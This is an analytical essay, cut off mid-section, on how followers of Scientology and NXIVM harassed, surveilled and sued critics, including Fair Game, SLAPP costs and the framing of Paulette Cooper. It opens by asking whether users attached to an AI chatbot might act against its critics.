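# How followers of high-demand groups harass and sue critics, and whether attached users might do the same for an AI system

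## High-demand groups, their critics, and how to weigh the evidence

Members of some religious and self-improvement groups have harassed, spied on and sued people who criticised their leader. In the 1970s Scientologists forged a bomb threat in the name of Paulette Cooper, an American author who had published a book criticising their church. Decades later Clare Bronfman, an heiress to the Seagram liquor fortune, paid for lawsuits against critics of NXIVM, a self-help company based near Albany, New York. Criminal investigators examined both campaigns, which is why Scientology and NXIVM are the best-documented cases of followers acting against a leader's critics. Since 2025 some users of AI chatbots have campaigned to save a system they felt attached to, and it is an open question whether such attachment could lead users to act against a system's critics.

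### What counts as a high-demand group

A high-demand group demands unusual obedience, time, money or secrecy from its members, usually under a leader whose authority they may not question. Most people would call it a "cult", but scholars of religion mostly avoid the word, partly because people disagree about what it means. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) point out in *The C word* that one speaker may mean strange beliefs, another abusive leadership, and a third just a theology different from their own.

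The definitions that do exist have a different fault. *Recruitment methods and impacts of cults and 'organised fringe groups'* (2025), the guidance note for an inquiry into cults by the parliament of the Australian state of Victoria, offers one that Louis West and Michael Langone wrote in 1986. It describes a cult as a group that shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing, and uses manipulative techniques to advance its leaders' goals, to the actual or possible detriment of members, their families or the community. Because this definition already includes manipulation and harm, a study that uses it to select groups cannot then count them as findings about cults.

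The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki avoided circularity by leaving abuse out of his definition of a cult, which ICSA Today printed as "an ideological organization held together by charismatic relationships and demanding total commitment". He treated abuse as a risk that follows because members' adulation tends to corrupt the leader, a claim that can be tested. But heavy demands are common. The Conversation's *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions* gives the Catholic Church and the US Marine Corps as examples of organisations that rely on strict obedience, so heavy demands alone don't identify the groups that harass or sue their critics.

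The politer term, "high demand", has problems too. *A Cult by Any Other Name* (Laycock, 2024) traces it to a 1972 book by Dean Kelley on why conservative churches were growing. Kelley meant it as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for explaining how movements behave. By 1979 anti-cult campaigners were using it as a more persuasive substitute for "cult", and Laycock argues that it now carries the same prejudice while sounding more expert. A similar dispute arose in Victoria in July 2026. *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (Parliament of Victoria, 2026), a committee report, concluded that "cult" had no place in legislation, preferred "coercive high-control group", and said that reform should address groups' conduct, not their beliefs. Doherty (2026), an opponent of the inquiry, replied in an opinion piece, *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release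 Debacle*, that this was the old stereotype under a new name.

Laycock and Doherty are right that replacing the word "cult" changes little. The safer practice is to use "high-demand" only to describe a group's demands, which an outsider can check, and to prove any harassment separately. Thomas and Graham-Hyde oppose the word "cult" but accept it where it helps survivors of abuse say what happened to them.

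Here, "critic" means anyone a group treats as an opponent for what they say or investigate, whether journalist, former member, academic or regulator. The term has to be broad because the groups themselves target many kinds of people. In a sentencing memorandum on Nancy Salzman, NXIVM's president, the U.S. Attorney's Office (2021) listed senior politicians, reporters and the company's own lawyers among the targets of NXIVM's surveillance.

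### Scientology and NXIVM

L. Ron Hubbard, an American science-fiction writer, founded the Church of Scientology in 1954. In 1966 he set up the Guardian's Office, which ran the church's legal, public relations and intelligence work until the Office of Special Affairs took over in the early 1980s. The Guardian's Office issued its instructions as numbered written programmes, which later helped investigators a good deal. Hubbard's Fair Game policy, from the 1960s, allowed members to harm declared enemies of Scientology without penalty from the church.

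Keith Raniere founded NXIVM with Salzman in 1998. In *Sentencing Memorandum*, Garaufis (2020), the federal judge who tried Raniere, described the company as a self-styled executive coaching and self-help organisation that worked as a pyramid scheme, in which members paid thousands of dollars for workshops and NXIVM promised them payments or services for enrolling others. Members called Raniere "the Vanguard". In 2015 he created DOS, a secret society of women inside NXIVM. Recruits handed over "collateral" as a guarantee that they would neither leave nor talk. This included sexually explicit photographs, rights to assets, and damaging confessions, true or false. Bronfman sat on NXIVM's executive board from at least 2009 to 2018. In June 2019 a jury convicted Raniere of racketeering, sex trafficking, forced labour conspiracy and related crimes. He has continued to contest the case, most recently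 in *Raniere v. United States of America* (2026), a petition to the Supreme Court filed after an appeals court refused in December 2025 to rehear his arguments.

### Ordered, funded, volunteered

Followers' actions against a critic can be ordered, funded or volunteered. Guardian's Office agents acted on instruction, Bronfman paid other people to act, and some followers act unasked, out of devotion to the leader or anger on the leader's behalf. One campaign can include all three kinds of action, and one person can move between them.

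Who is to blame depends on how the attack came about. If it was ordered, responsibility extends up the chain of command to whoever wrote the order, and prosecutors can charge everyone involved with conspiracy. If a follower pays for it, the lawyers and private detectives she hires need not share the group's beliefs, so one rich devotee can do as much damage as a crowd. If a follower volunteers, the responsibility is primarily the follower's. The leader may share it, for instance after years of telling followers that critics are dangerous, but that link is hard to prove and such talk is often lawful.

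The distinction between volunteers and followers who are paid or ordered to act matters even more for any comparison with a chatbot, which has no payroll and may give no orders. Followers can supply the money themselves, as at NXIVM, where Bronfman gave the company and Raniere's other ventures more than $100 million, by Garaufis's account. A wealthy user devoted to a chatbot could likewise hire lawyers without being paid. A chatbot can also produce text that urges its user to do something, so one has to check the evidence for whether it does. The company behind the chatbot does have staff and lawyers, but a user may be loyal to the model and opposed to the company, as in #Keep4o, the users' campaign against OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Volunteers are therefore the natural point of comparison, and much of the Scientology record bears on chatbots only indirectly because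 it concerns people under orders.

### What a weak lawsuit costs

Any of these followers can sue a critic, and the suit can hurt the critic even if it fails. The American professors Penelope Canan and George Pring are usually credited with the term "strategic lawsuit against public participation," or SLAPP. They meant suits over what citizens told government bodies, but the term now covers any suit intended to burden a speaker with cost and worry, whether or not the claimant could win.

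Filing a civil complaint in a US federal court costs roughly $400. *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg, 2025) estimates the median cost of defeating a typical meritless defamation suit at $39,000, and the bill sometimes runs into the millions. A follower who writes the complaint himself, with or without a chatbot's help, can therefore impose nearly a hundred dollars of expense for every dollar he spends. If he pays a lawyer a hypothetical but modest $5,000 to draft it, the ratio is still about seven to one.

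Suppose he has a one in a hundred chance of winning $100,000. The suit is then worth $1,000 to him on average, so nobody suing for the money would pay $5,000 to bring it. Somebody who wanted the critic to suffer might think $5,000 cheap, because the suit would cost the critic $39,000.

These figures call for some caution because Keating and colleagues were estimating a typical case and wrote for the Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns for laws against such suits. The ratio also narrows as a case goes on, since the claimant has to pay lawyers too, but this does little to help a critic sued by someone very rich. Czochara (2026) describes how claimants raise the defence's costs by dragging out proceedings and making invasive demands in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Thirty-eight US states and the District of Columbia now have statutes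 that let a defendant ask for early dismissal, often with legal costs.

Motive is harder to judge. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes SLAPPs as suits meant to bully rather than to win. That description fits a calculating claimant but fits a believer badly, because he may be sure that the critic lied about his leader and fully expect the court to agree. His suit burdens the critic just as much. When devoted followers sue, the burden on the defendant is therefore a better guide than the followers' state of mind, which outsiders can seldom establish.

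### Grades of proof

The evidence for claims about these groups varies widely in strength. A criminal conviction is the strongest, because it requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it covers only the crimes charged. For example, the U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement, *NXIVM Executive Board Member Clare Bronfman Sentenced to 81 Months in Prison*, lists two offences, neither of which is harassment of a critic: conspiracy to conceal and harbour aliens for financial gain, and fraudulent use of personal identification. Salzman's conviction is more relevant to harassment, because she admitted a racketeering conspiracy that included conspiring to commit identity theft, and prosecutors tied that to the surveillance of NXIVM's enemies.

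Stipulated evidence ranks nearly as high. The defendants and the prosecution agree on a written account of what the prosecution would prove, and a judge decides the case on it. Scientology officials did this in Washington in 1979. The lack of cross-examination weakens the evidence, but the defendants had good lawyers and strong reasons to dispute the facts, and they chose not to.

Most of what is on record about Bronfman and the critics comes from findings that Judge Garaufis made at her sentencing by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning he thought them more likely than not to be true. He explained that a judge at sentencing may consider uncharged conduct, need not follow the rules of evidence that govern a trial, and may rely on testimony from a trial in which the defendant took no part. He concluded that Bronfman had used her wealth to intimidate and take revenge on people who challenged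 NXIVM. The evidence did not persuade him that she knew of DOS before June 2017 or that she knowingly paid for sex trafficking. His refusal to make those two findings is a reason to trust the ones he did make. They contributed to a sentence of 81 months, when the advisory range for her two offences was 21 to 27 months.

A civil allegation is much weaker. It is one side's account in a complaint, and if the parties settle, no court ever tests it.

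A former member who testifies under oath and faces cross-examination deserves more credit than the same person writing a memoir. But even sworn insiders can have interests of their own. Lauren Salzman, a senior member of DOS, had pleaded guilty and was awaiting sentence when she testified at Raniere's trial, so she had a reason to please the prosecution. She also knew things no outsider could have known. Some scholars discount former members as embittered, but Thomas and Graham-Hyde think scholars should listen to former members more carefully.

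Surveys and experiments provide a different kind of evidence, statistical association. A study may find that people who feel at one with a leader more often say they would fight for him. That finding does not show that they would actually do so, and it cannot identify who forged a letter. But court records are poor evidence of why some followers act and others do not, and surveys are more useful for that question.

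### The critics who fell silent

Nearly all the good evidence comes from campaigns that eventually failed. Cooper's story is public because FBI agents seized Scientology's files in 1977, and NXIVM's because former members talked to reporters and then to prosecutors. Critics who gave in leave much less evidence. According to Keating and colleagues, a settlement may require a defendant to pay compensation, stop the criticism or apologise. FIRE notes that a suit is also a warning to other would-be critics. Someone who reads about the suit and decides not to write leaves no record.

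The Victorian inquiry met the same difficulty. It took much of its evidence in confidence because many witnesses said speaking put them at real risk. According to Doherty, on the day the report came out, an official email exposed the addresses of hundreds of people who had made submissions, including confidential ones. The exposure may make it harder to find witnesses for the next inquiry.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction. A group that demands a lot of its members but leaves its critics alone produces no raids or trials, so it is missing from the record too. Of the 317 people who chose to answer the Victorian committee's anonymous questionnaire, 94.9% reported psychological harm, but Doherty is right that such a small, self-selected sample cannot describe members in general. Nobody has counted the high-demand groups or the critics each has faced, so we cannot use the Scientology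 and NXIVM cases to calculate how often such groups harass or sue their critics.

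## Written orders: Scientology's Fair Game policy

Fair Game was a written rule that Hubbard set out in policy letters, the numbered instructions he used to run Scientology. His staff had to obey them. In one letter of October 1967, he made it a "high crime" for an executive to tell staff to ignore a policy letter, and both the executive and any employee who complied risked the penalties for treason. Sir John Foster, a British lawyer and politician, reprinted that letter and many others in *Enquiry into the Practice and Effects of Scientology*, his 1971 report to the British government. Former members later filed facsimiles of some of the same letters in American lawsuits. People who quote Fair Game often change its wording or date, so the originals are worth reading closely.

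### Advice on lawsuits, 1955 to 1960

Hubbard's advice on using the courts is about ten years older than Fair Game. It comes from a long article on how Scientologists should present their subject to the public. Jerry Whitfield, a former member, attached a reprint of the article to his testimony, *Declaration of Jerry Whitfield* (1993). Stephen Kent, a sociologist at the University of Alberta, dates its first appearance to March 1955 in *Declaration on behalf of Mr. Wollersheim* (1999), his expert evidence for another former member.

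The best-known sentence is about a lawsuit: "The purpose of the suit is to harass and discourage rather than to win." Hubbard added that enough harassment would usually end the target's professional life, and wrote, "If possible, of course, ruin him utterly." He was writing about people who used Scientology's copyrighted material without permission, such as a rival group holding its own meetings. Kent quotes the lines about harassment and ruin to explain Scientology's attitude to lawsuits in general, which is a broader subject than Hubbard was addressing.

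Other parts of the article do cover critics. Hubbard told Scientologists to sue for slander "at the slightest chance" so that newspapers would stop mentioning Scientology. A Scientologist arrested for practising was to serve a $100,000 suit on whoever had signed the warrant, within two or three hours, and to dismiss any lawyer who advised against it. "The only way to defend anything is to ATTACK," Hubbard wrote, and he applied this to conversation, public debate and the courts. Founders of organisations rarely put their motive for suing in print and tell followers to adopt it, as Hubbard did here.

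By 1960 Hubbard had extended the idea beyond lawsuits. In a policy letter that August, which Kent quotes, he told Scientologists under attack to "find or manufacture enough threat against them to cause them to sue for peace".

### Suppressive persons, 1965

In 1965 Hubbard created a formal category for Scientology's enemies, the suppressive person, which he defined as someone who "actively seeks to suppress or damage Scientology or a Scientologist by Suppressive Acts". The acts he listed included reporting Scientologists to the authorities in order to suppress Scientology, and spreading malicious rumours about its leaders. Publicly leaving Scientology was a high crime, and one of the penalties was becoming "fair game".

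He called the consequence the Fair Game Law. The Scientology Money Project's *Fair Game*, a compilation by critics of the church, quotes the original letter of December 1965, under which a fair-game person "may not be further protected by the codes and disciplines of Scientology". Another letter, of March 1965, withdrew this protection from anyone who rejected Scientology, whether or not they had ever belonged to it. The rule could therefore apply to outside journalists as well as former members.

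Read alone, the December definition resembles expulsion from a club, after which the person is protected by the law but not by the club's rules. But Hubbard had already used the phrase more aggressively in a September 1965 letter about splinter groups that had taken Scientology's material, writing, "They are fair game, can be sued or harassed."

### Instructions to staff, 1966

In several letters of February 1966, Hubbard told employees how to respond to attackers. An inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria had led to a law against Scientology. Hubbard blamed his staff there for agreeing to an investigation of Scientology when he had approved only an investigation of mental healing as a whole. He now forbade employees to agree to another investigation of Scientology. They were to identify the attacker, look for crimes in the attacker's past, and feed "lurid" evidence to newspapers. "Make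 it rough, rough on attackers all the way," he wrote.

He also set up a Public Investigation Section of professional investigators, whose output was to be measured by the number of cases it successfully investigated and the number of derogatory news stories about Scientology's enemies that appeared each week. In a ranking of methods, he said libel suits were useful for slowing an attack, but he thought only noisy investigation and similar measures would stop it.

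Hubbard set limits in the same letters. He said that evidence must be honest, with "none of it framed", and that the section would prosper only if its members kept out of private vendettas. He also wrote, "No act which will make an investigator liable to criminal prosecution may be ordered." These passages are the strongest evidence in the record for the church's claim that Hubbard never authorised crime. He was confident that he did not need to resort to crime because he believed every attacker had a serious crime to hide. He left no instructions for what investigators should do if they found nothing.

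### The letter of 18 October 1967

The most quoted version of Fair Game comes from a one-page table of penalties for Scientology's staff. *Evidence in Support of Gerald Armstrong's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Greene, 1994) includes a facsimile among its exhibits. Hubbard ranked misbehaviour in "conditions" and gave each a punishment. A staff member in the condition of Liability, for example, lost his pay, wore a dirty grey rag on his left arm and could not leave the premises.

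The entry for Enemy is harsher. After the words "SP Order. Fair game", Hubbard wrote that an enemy "may be deprived of property or injured by any means by any Scientologist", and that the Scientologist who did it would face no discipline. He ended the entry by writing that an enemy may be "tricked, sued or lied to or destroyed".

Scientologists normally lived under close discipline. Foster reprinted orders in which officials punished members for writing letters about disappointing results or for staying away from a course. A member who cheated or injured another Scientologist could expect punishment too. Once officials had declared someone an enemy, Scientology no longer punished members for harming that person. This resembles medieval outlawry, in which anyone could harm the outlaw without punishment, except that Hubbard could not suspend the law of the land. A Scientologist who stole from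 an enemy could still be arrested.

The 1967 clause therefore differed from the 1966 instructions, which went to investigators who had an assignment and a supervisor. The clause assigned nothing, but any member could act on it without being asked. A follower who harassed an enemy on his own initiative was in one sense a volunteer, but he had his leader's written permission and could reasonably expect approval. Staff could also read the clause as an instruction, because "tricked, sued or lied to or destroyed" lists methods as well as things their superiors would forgive.

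Scientology could declare someone an enemy for a minor act. On 30 November 1967, six weeks after the letter, an official at Hubbard's English headquarters declared a Londoner both an enemy and a suppressive person for demanding a refund of fees. In February 1968, officials aboard one of Scientology's ships declared a student an enemy for rejecting an internal tribunal's findings and saying she was leaving.

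### What Hubbard cancelled

Hubbard changed the penalties on 21 July 1968, in a letter marked as cancelling the one from October 1967. An enemy could now be "restrained or imprisoned", and lost the protection of "any rules or laws of the group he sought to injure". Hubbard removed the phrase "fair game" and the permission to trick, sue, lie to or destroy an enemy.

Three months later, on 21 October, Hubbard wrote a very short letter headed "Cancellation of Fair Game". It said that "the practice of declaring people FAIR GAME will cease" and barred the phrase from disciplinary orders. The only reason he gave was that it "causes bad public relations." He ended by saying that Scientology's existing policies on how to deal with suppressive persons still applied.

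Commentators often overlook the July letter. Apologetics Index's *Scientology's "Fair Game" Policy* (2001) prints a reader's argument that the 1967 letter is still in effect because the October letter did not change the treatment of suppressive persons. But the July letter had already replaced the 1967 letter. The page's definition also lists the clause's verbs in the wrong order. Foster made a similar mistake about the dates. He reprinted the July letter in full but wrote that the old clause applied until October, and his footnote misdates it to 1966.

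Scientology's own paperwork was also inconsistent. In October 1970 Hubbard cancelled a group of penalty letters, including the one of 18 October 1967, which he had supposedly cancelled more than two years before. Either somebody at headquarters had lost track of the earlier cancellation, or some staff were still using the 1967 text.

### The dispute over cancellation

The church has argued both that Fair Game has ended and that critics have always misunderstood it. In *Plaintiff Reply re Demurrer* (1992), a filing against former member Gerald Armstrong, its lawyers wrote that Fair Game was not part of current doctrine and "never did mean what Armstrong claims it meant". Hubbard had likewise denied, in a 1976 sworn statement, ever intending to authorise "illegal or harassment type acts against anyone".

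Mike Rinder, a former senior church official, published a reply to this position as stated on the website of the STAND League, a group that defends Scientology. By his account, the League holds that opponents misinterpreted the term "fair game" and that it lost all meaning once Hubbard cancelled it. Rinder asks readers to imagine Hubbard telling followers to "sucker punch" enemies, then banning the phrase without changing how they were to treat enemies. Followers who kept hitting people by surprise would still be sucker-punching them. Rinder thinks Hubbard swore his oath to avoid prosecution, and that Hubbard's policy letters contradict it.

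The church's reading fits some of the documents. The December 1965 definition describes a loss of internal protection, and the July 1968 letter dropped the worst clause. In a 1972 letter on answering hostile rumours, which Greene also filed, Hubbard told staff to "impede or destroy" the source of a smear campaign "by non-criminal means". The church's 1991 version of the suppressive-persons letter states that nothing in it justifies breaking the law. Rinder regards such sentences as an escape hatch, which Hubbard wrote so that somebody could quote them later.

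But the 1967 clause cannot be read as merely removing membership rights, because it says what members may do to an enemy. The July letter also kept the rule's most important feature, which was that an enemy had no protection under any of the group's rules. Someone in that position has no internal remedy when a member lies to him or takes his property, so the permission could survive even after the words that spelled it out were removed. Hubbard gave embarrassment as his reason for the October letter and did not tell members that harming enemies was wrong.

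Kent adds evidence to the dispute from 1991, long after the cancellation. That year the church issued new policy volumes without the term "fair game". It also had a confidential training checklist for investigations officers in the Department of Special Affairs, which had replaced the Guardian's Office. Trainees had to demonstrate why the only way to defend anything is to attack, and they had to read the 1955 article and the 1960 letter about manufacturing a threat. The checklist also assigned the original September 1965 letter on splinter groups, including the line that said these groups could be sued or harassed. The church had removed that line in a 1983 revision, and Kent notes that the checklist did specify the revised version for other items.

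This is good evidence of what the church taught its investigators in 1991, but weaker evidence of what they then did. Kent was writing for one side in a lawsuit. His declaration for Larry Wollersheim largely repeats, paragraph for paragraph, *Declaration on behalf of Mr. Ehrlich* (Kent, 1999), which he had signed five days earlier and which applies the same documents to Dennis Erlich, another former member. So the two declarations count as one analysis. His inference that the aggressive conduct had never stopped needs support from actual cases.

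David Miscavige, who succeeded Hubbard as leader, gave a third account in a 1994 sworn statement, which The Scientology Money Project reproduces. He said that the Guardian's Office had run itself in secret and had used "unscrupulous means" against supposed enemies, contrary to Scientology's policy. He said there would be no Fair Game retaliation because he had removed that office and put "a permanent end to their abuses". This is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' claim that Fair Game never meant what critics took it to mean, because Miscavige, like the critics, used the term for retaliation against enemies. He disputed only who was responsible and whether it continued.

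### Allard: a false charge of theft

The first of two California judgments describes an official using the phrase after it was cancelled. L. Gene Allard joined Scientology in 1969 and rose to handle money for its Los Angeles organisation. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Allard v. Church of Scientology of California* (1976), he told his superior in May or June 1969 that he wanted to leave. Lawrence Krieger, the church's highest-ranking justice official in California, warned him that if he left without permission he would be fair game, and that "we'll come and find you and we'll bring you back". Hubbard had ended the practice of declaring people fair game more than seven months earlier.

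Allard left one night in June with documents from the office safe and gave them to the tax authorities in Kansas City. His superior told police that $23,000 in Swiss francs was missing. Police arrested Allard in Florida, and he spent 21 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. The deputy district attorney said church members had been evasive when he questioned them.

Allard sued for malicious prosecution, the civil wrong of having someone charged with a crime maliciously and without good cause. The jury awarded him $50,000 in compensation and $250,000 in punitive damages. On appeal, the church argued that the trial had become an attack on its religion, violating its First Amendment right to free exercise. It also denied authorising the prosecution.

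The judges rejected both arguments. They said the case depended on whether Allard or the church's witnesses were lying, so a policy that let Scientologists lie to enemies was directly relevant. They did not regard evidence of the policy as a judgment on anyone's faith. They also called Fair Game "an official authorization" to treat enemies as the church had treated Allard, which helped justify punitive damages against the organisation itself. The trial judge had given the church almost the whole trial to produce evidence that it had repealed the policy, but it had failed to.

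The judges cut the punitive damages to $50,000 because they suspected that anger had driven the jury's figure, which left Allard with $100,000 in total. Their account of the facts needs some care, because they described the evidence as very conflicting and, as appeal judges do, related the version that supported the winner. The verdict shows that a jury believed Allard over the church.

### Wollersheim: a business ruined

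The campaign in the second case began more than a decade after the cancellation. Larry Wollersheim ran a photography business in which most of the employees and many of the customers were Scientologists. He left the church in 1979, in poor mental health. The California Court of Appeal's *Wollersheim v. Church of Scientology* (1989) describes what the jury could conclude happened next. Scientology's leaders told members who worked for him to resign, members who bought from him to stop ordering, and those who owed him money not to pay. The debts had passed to a finance company, so when the bills went unpaid he lost his line of credit, and the business went bankrupt.

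Wollersheim sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress. His claim also covered the church's treatment of him as a member, including pressure to cut off his family and the use of things he had said in confidential counselling. In 1986 a jury awarded him $5 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages.

The church argued that all of this was protected religious practice. It relied on a 1987 federal decision that allowed Jehovah's Witnesses to shun former members even when the shunning harmed them. The appeal judges accepted that Scientology was a religion. They said that the Constitution protects belief absolutely but actions based on belief only in part, and that a state may discourage a religious practice if it has a compelling interest in doing so.

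The judges then distinguished Fair Game from shunning. The woman in the Jehovah's Witness case had suffered because her former friends would not associate with her, whereas Wollersheim's former friends had set out to bankrupt him, and some had refused to pay debts they legally owed. The judges doubted that this was a religious practice at all, but held that even a core religious practice of this kind would have no immunity. They called it "arguably legal" for Scientologists to stop working for a critic or doing business with him. But the deliberate attempt to ruin Wollersheim and the refusal to pay debts put the campaign beyond the protection of the shunning decision.

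The ruling also shows that Fair Game helped keep a member obedient before he left. Wollersheim had known about the policy since 1970. The judges held that his later participation was involuntary because he feared the policy, he faced the threat of a large bill for past courses, and members had once held him captive on a ship. The counselling sessions therefore lost the constitutional protection they would normally have.

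The judges considered the award far too large. The punitive damages alone exceeded the church's proven net worth of $16 million, and even Wollersheim's lawyer had suggested only six or seven million. The judges reduced the total to $2.5 million, made up of $500,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The church kept contesting the judgment for years. The Village Voice's *Scientology's Crushing Defeat* reports that it finally paid about $8.67 million in May 2002, more than two-thirds of it interest. Westword's *Follow That Story* reports that the church responded that the judgment concerned an entity it had since restructured.

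### From the letter to the act

Fair Game is strong evidence of intent and permission because both are in Hubbard's own writing, not inferred from his followers' behaviour. He wrote that a lawsuit could serve to harass, and later that any member could injure an enemy without punishment. When federal prosecutors asked a judge to sentence two leaders of the Guardian's Office in 1980, they quoted the 1967 clause to cast doubt on the defendants' claim that their church prohibited illegal acts.

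The policy's existence does not prove that it led to any particular act. Rinder describes notices from 1968 in which Hubbard named certain people as fair game and ordered members of the Sea Org, Scientology's elite corps, to use "Process R2-45" on them. He says this refers to shooting someone with a .45 pistol, but he cites no case in which a member carried out the order.

Foster thought that Scientology had acted on its Fair Game policy, and he gave two examples. In the first, Hubbard signed a declaration that a senior defector was fair game, and Scientology's leaders then wrote to third parties accusing the man of theft and perversion. In the second, a Scientologist sued to get his fees back, and the leadership then brought a private prosecution against him for theft. A court acquitted him. Foster doesn't say that anyone had declared this second man fair game, so the case is evidence of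 retaliation but not necessarily of the policy.

The California juries had evidence beyond the letter. Allard's jury heard about Krieger's threat and a false report that Allard's own superior made within weeks of it. Wollersheim's heard evidence that leaders had told particular people to resign, stop buying or withhold payment. The church's lawyers had a stronger argument in 1992, when they cited an earlier appeal decision to argue that the mere existence of a fair game policy could not make the church liable. Allard and Wollersheim won because they could connect the policy to what identifiable people had done to them.

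Hubbard's letter gave members general permission to act against critics, so a member who did so without further orders might leave no evidence linking him to the letter. An attack by a member with a purely private grudge would look much the same. To trace an attack to an organisation, investigators need a document that names the critic and assigns someone to act, and the Guardian's Office wrote many of these.

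## Seized files: the operations against Paulette Cooper

Paulette Cooper, a freelance writer in New York, criticised Scientology in a 1969 article for the magazine *Queen* and in a 1971 book, *The Scandal of Scientology*. The Guardian's Office kept files on its operations against her, often under the code name "Mrs. Lovely", and the FBI seized many of them in 1977. Outsiders can therefore read some of the organisation's plans for her in its own words. The files have gaps, though, and much of the evidence that fills them comes from defectors or from Cooper herself, who spent years suing the church.

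### The Guardian's Office

In 1979, nine Scientology officials agreed to a statement of the evidence in their criminal case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The *Stipulation of Evidence* describes their department, the Guardian's Office, at length. Hubbard, as Scientology's leader, had overall supervision of the office. His wife, Mary Sue Hubbard, supervised it as Controller and reported to him. Jane Kember, the Guardian, ran it from day to day at Saint Hill Manor in Sussex, England, and reported to Mary Sue Hubbard. Henning Heldt ran the American branch from Los Angeles, with local offices under him in Washington and about thirty other cities.

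Each office had several bureaus, three of which dealt with critics. *The Guardian's Office of Scientology* (Lane, 2005), a sociology thesis that draws heavily on court papers and press reports, describes how they worked together. Public Relations watched the press and could refer hostile articles to Legal for possible lawsuits. Information, called Intelligence until 1973, collected material on enemies and ran the secret operations.

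Michael Meisner, who joined in 1973 and soon ran the Information Bureau in Washington, trained for several months in Los Angeles. He learned to recruit covert agents, place them in organisations, assume false identities and steal documents. He also learned the filing system, in which officers put the abbreviated titles of each document's author and intended recipients in the top corner. Anyone with an organisation chart could later work out who had written an order and who was supposed to have seen it.

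### Counting the lawsuits

The usual figure for Scientology's lawsuits against Cooper is 19. It dates to at least 1982, when it appeared in a California newspaper report, *Redondo couple, N.Y. writer named in Scientology lawsuit*, and seems to be Cooper's own running total.

In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientology Critics Assail Aggressiveness of Church*, Rawitch and Gillette (1978) counted eight libel suits that the church had filed over Cooper's book in California, New York, Canada, Australia and Great Britain. Cooper said the book had never been on sale in Britain. The church also made her a defendant in its case against another author, Robert Kaufman, on the ground that she had encouraged him to write. By November 1979 Cooper put the totals at 14 suits and $42,000 in legal fees, according to Gordon (1979), in *Scientologists Plotted To Frame A Critic as a Criminal, Files Show*.

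The nineteenth suit was over a charity auction at the Hollywood Palladium in 1981. A couple from Redondo Beach had allegedly handed out a critical magazine article at the door, and the church sought compensation for its losses and $2 million in punitive damages. It claimed that Cooper, who had not been there, had conspired with the couple. A year later the suit was still dormant. Nineteen is a believable total for suits of every kind, though none of these reports lists them all. As a count of libel suits over the book, it is more than double the number that Rawitch and Gillette found.

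Cooper said in 1982 that no court had ever given judgment against her, but her publisher gave in to the suits. Tower Publications withdrew the book soon after the first ones arrived. In 1973 it paid the church $500 and apologised for any "half-truths or misstatements of fact", explaining that a defence would cost more than it was worth. The withdrawal must have mattered more to the church than the money.

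Cooper sued the church for harassment in 1972, alleging among other things that its agents had trespassed on her property and tapped her telephone. The FBI later listed among the seized papers a three-page document, dated May 1972, on "intelligence operations against Paulette Cooper".

### The bomb threats

On 6 December 1972 a young woman who called herself Margie Shepherd came to Cooper's apartment with a petition for the United Farm Workers union. In *The Perils of Paulette*, Cooper (2024) recalls that the visitor kept her gloves on in a hot room and asked for a glass of water, so Cooper left her alone for a moment to get it. Cooper signed the petition and wrote a small cheque, and she later used the date on the cheque to work out when the visit had happened.

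Two days later, somebody posted the first of two typed bomb threats to the Church of Scientology in New York. James Meisler, the church's public relations official, gave the FBI a list of people who might have a grudge against him, and Cooper was on it. The wording also pointed to her. The writer complained of "books closing in on me", an operation and a swollen tongue. Cooper had written several books, had recently had surgery, which she had mentioned on television, and had a minor abnormality of the tongue. One of the letters had her fingerprint on it.

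Later that month a man put a gun to the head of Cooper's cousin Joy, who looked like Cooper and had just taken over her old apartment, and then tried to strangle her. Cooper believes she was the one he had come to kill, and Lane is inclined to agree. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the rest of the case, because the attacker escaped and Rawitch and Gillette found no indication that Scientologists had ever physically harmed anyone as a matter of policy.

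Cooper went to the grand jury without a lawyer because she assumed it wanted her as an expert on Scientology. The prosecutor told her she was the target. She came back with lawyers waiting outside and swore she had never touched the letters, and he asked her to explain the fingerprint. On 17 May 1973 the grand jury indicted her on two counts of posting bomb threats and one of perjury for denying it. She faced up to fifteen years in prison.

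The prosecutor knew that Scientologists had been harassing Cooper. By her account, he told her lawyers he thought it had driven her "over the edge", so in his view the harassment gave her a motive. An anonymous letter to her neighbours, which accused her of prostitution and mentioned a swollen tongue, also counted against her. Cooper argued that whoever wrote the letter had written the bomb threats. The prosecutor agreed that one person had written both, but concluded that it was Cooper.

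He offered to drop everything under seal if she would go back and confess. She refused. In the months after the indictment she spent more than $20,000 on lawyers and another $6,000 on psychiatric treatment, stopped eating, and fell to 83 pounds. That autumn she passed an examination under sodium pentothal, the so-called truth serum. The drug does not stop people lying, so the result was poor evidence, but the doctor who gave it insisted she was innocent. The government, perhaps less sure of winning, agreed to postpone the trial for a year if she saw a psychiatrist. No more threats came, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 16 September 1975 without clearing her.

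The main evidence of her innocence is a letter that Richard Weigand, an official of the Information Bureau, sent to Heldt in June 1974. John Marshall, a Canadian reporter, found it among the seized papers and described it in *Files Show Spy Reported Woman's Intimate Words* (Marshall, 1980). In the letter, Weigand reviewed an operative's past work and listed among the achievements that the operative had "conspired to entrap Mrs. Lovely into being arrested for a felony" she had not committed. Cooper had been arrested, and Weigand had no reason to tell Heldt she was innocent unless he believed it, though an official might exaggerate an agent's successes to a superior.

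It is less certain how the conspirators got the fingerprint. Cooper suspects they took it from the clipboard, because the print came from a finger of her left hand, which would have been holding the clipboard. Lori Taverna, a former Scientologist, told a different story to the Clearwater Commission (1982), which held public hearings on the church in Clearwater, Florida, where it had set up a large centre. She said a male member had told her that he once went into a building in midtown Manhattan to get a woman's fingerprints on a blank sheet or envelope. The woman had written a book against Scientology. He didn't know what the prints were for, but his superiors treated him as a hero and gave him free auditing, Scientology's form of counselling. Taverna's account is hearsay, and the visitor Cooper remembers was a woman. Both stories could be true if the office made more than one attempt.

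### The friend who wrote reports

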